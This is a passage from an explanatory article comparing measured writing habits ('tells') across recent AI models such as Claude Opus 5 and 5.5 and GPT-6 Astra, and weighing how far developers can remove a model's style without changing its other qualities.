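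The rest of the style changed much less. Graphite counts a word, phrase or pattern as a "tell" if a model uses it at least twice as often as people do, and Opus 5.5 had only 4 percent fewer tells than Opus 5. That figure understates the improvement, because a phrase that falls from 50 times the human rate to 3 times still counts as one tell. The difference in overall word use, which accounts for the size of each gap, fell by 19 percent. The score for mannered prose, which uses metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement, fell by 37 percent but stayed above the human score of 6.65. Opus 5 assigned the mannered-prose scores without knowing who had written each article, according to Clubic's *Les textes de Claude Opus 5.5 sont plus humains*. Any preference Opus 5 had for its own prose should have made the improvement look smaller.

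Opus 5.5 used "is genuinely" 26 times less often than Opus 5 but "can help you" eight times more often. Arena also found a sharp rise in hedges such as "perhaps" and "probably", according to menow.fr's *Claude Opus 5.5 écrit moins “comme une IA”*. OpenAI's models show a similar turnover. GPT-6 Astra had about 3,700 tells, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two models shared only 45 percent of the tells found in either. If their totals were about equal, roughly 1,400 of Astra's tells were new, though some may have been just under the threshold in Sol. Current chatbots no longer use "delve", according to a study by The Economist reprinted in Hindustan Times' *How to spot AI writing*.

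These comparisons can't show that suppressing one habit increases another, because Opus 5.5 is not a repaired Opus 5. Anthropic introduced it as the first model of a new family, with better coding and lower running costs, so "can help you" may have come from any part of the new training. Better evidence of substitution comes from a developer's logs in *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments*. Opus 5 had replaced em dashes with double hyphens but still joined clauses in the same way. The change appeared even within a single session, after the developer switched from another Claude model and changed nothing else. This substitution can't easily explain Graphite's result for Opus 5.5, because Graphite counts a double hyphen as an em dash.

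The new Claude model supports both sides on whether developers can isolate a style. Anthropic greatly reduced an obvious habit while improving the model's other abilities. But this did not isolate the habit, because almost everything else about the model changed too.

### How much of the argument survives

Retraining can be faster than the argument implies. According to Wu and colleagues, Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and replaced it three days later, under the same name, with a version that repeated itself less. But repetition may be easier to fix than a tone of voice, and it is unclear what else changed because comparable measurements of such recent models are scarce. A rollback like GPT-4o's is also quick and needs no diagnosis or list of words. It works only if an earlier version without the problem exists, and ChatGPT had been mentioning goblins for months before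 they became hard to miss in GPT-5.4.

Developers can partly isolate a style after a model is released. If they can list the style's words and phrases, they can remove most of them from the finished model with little measurable damage, even without knowing the cause. But they have no reliable way to remove a broad manner of speaking while leaving the chatbot's other qualities alone. Prompts can alter those qualities, phrase-level training doesn't remove features that nobody has listed, and switching to a new model changes everything at once. These limits apply to the methods tested so far, and most of those tests used small models.
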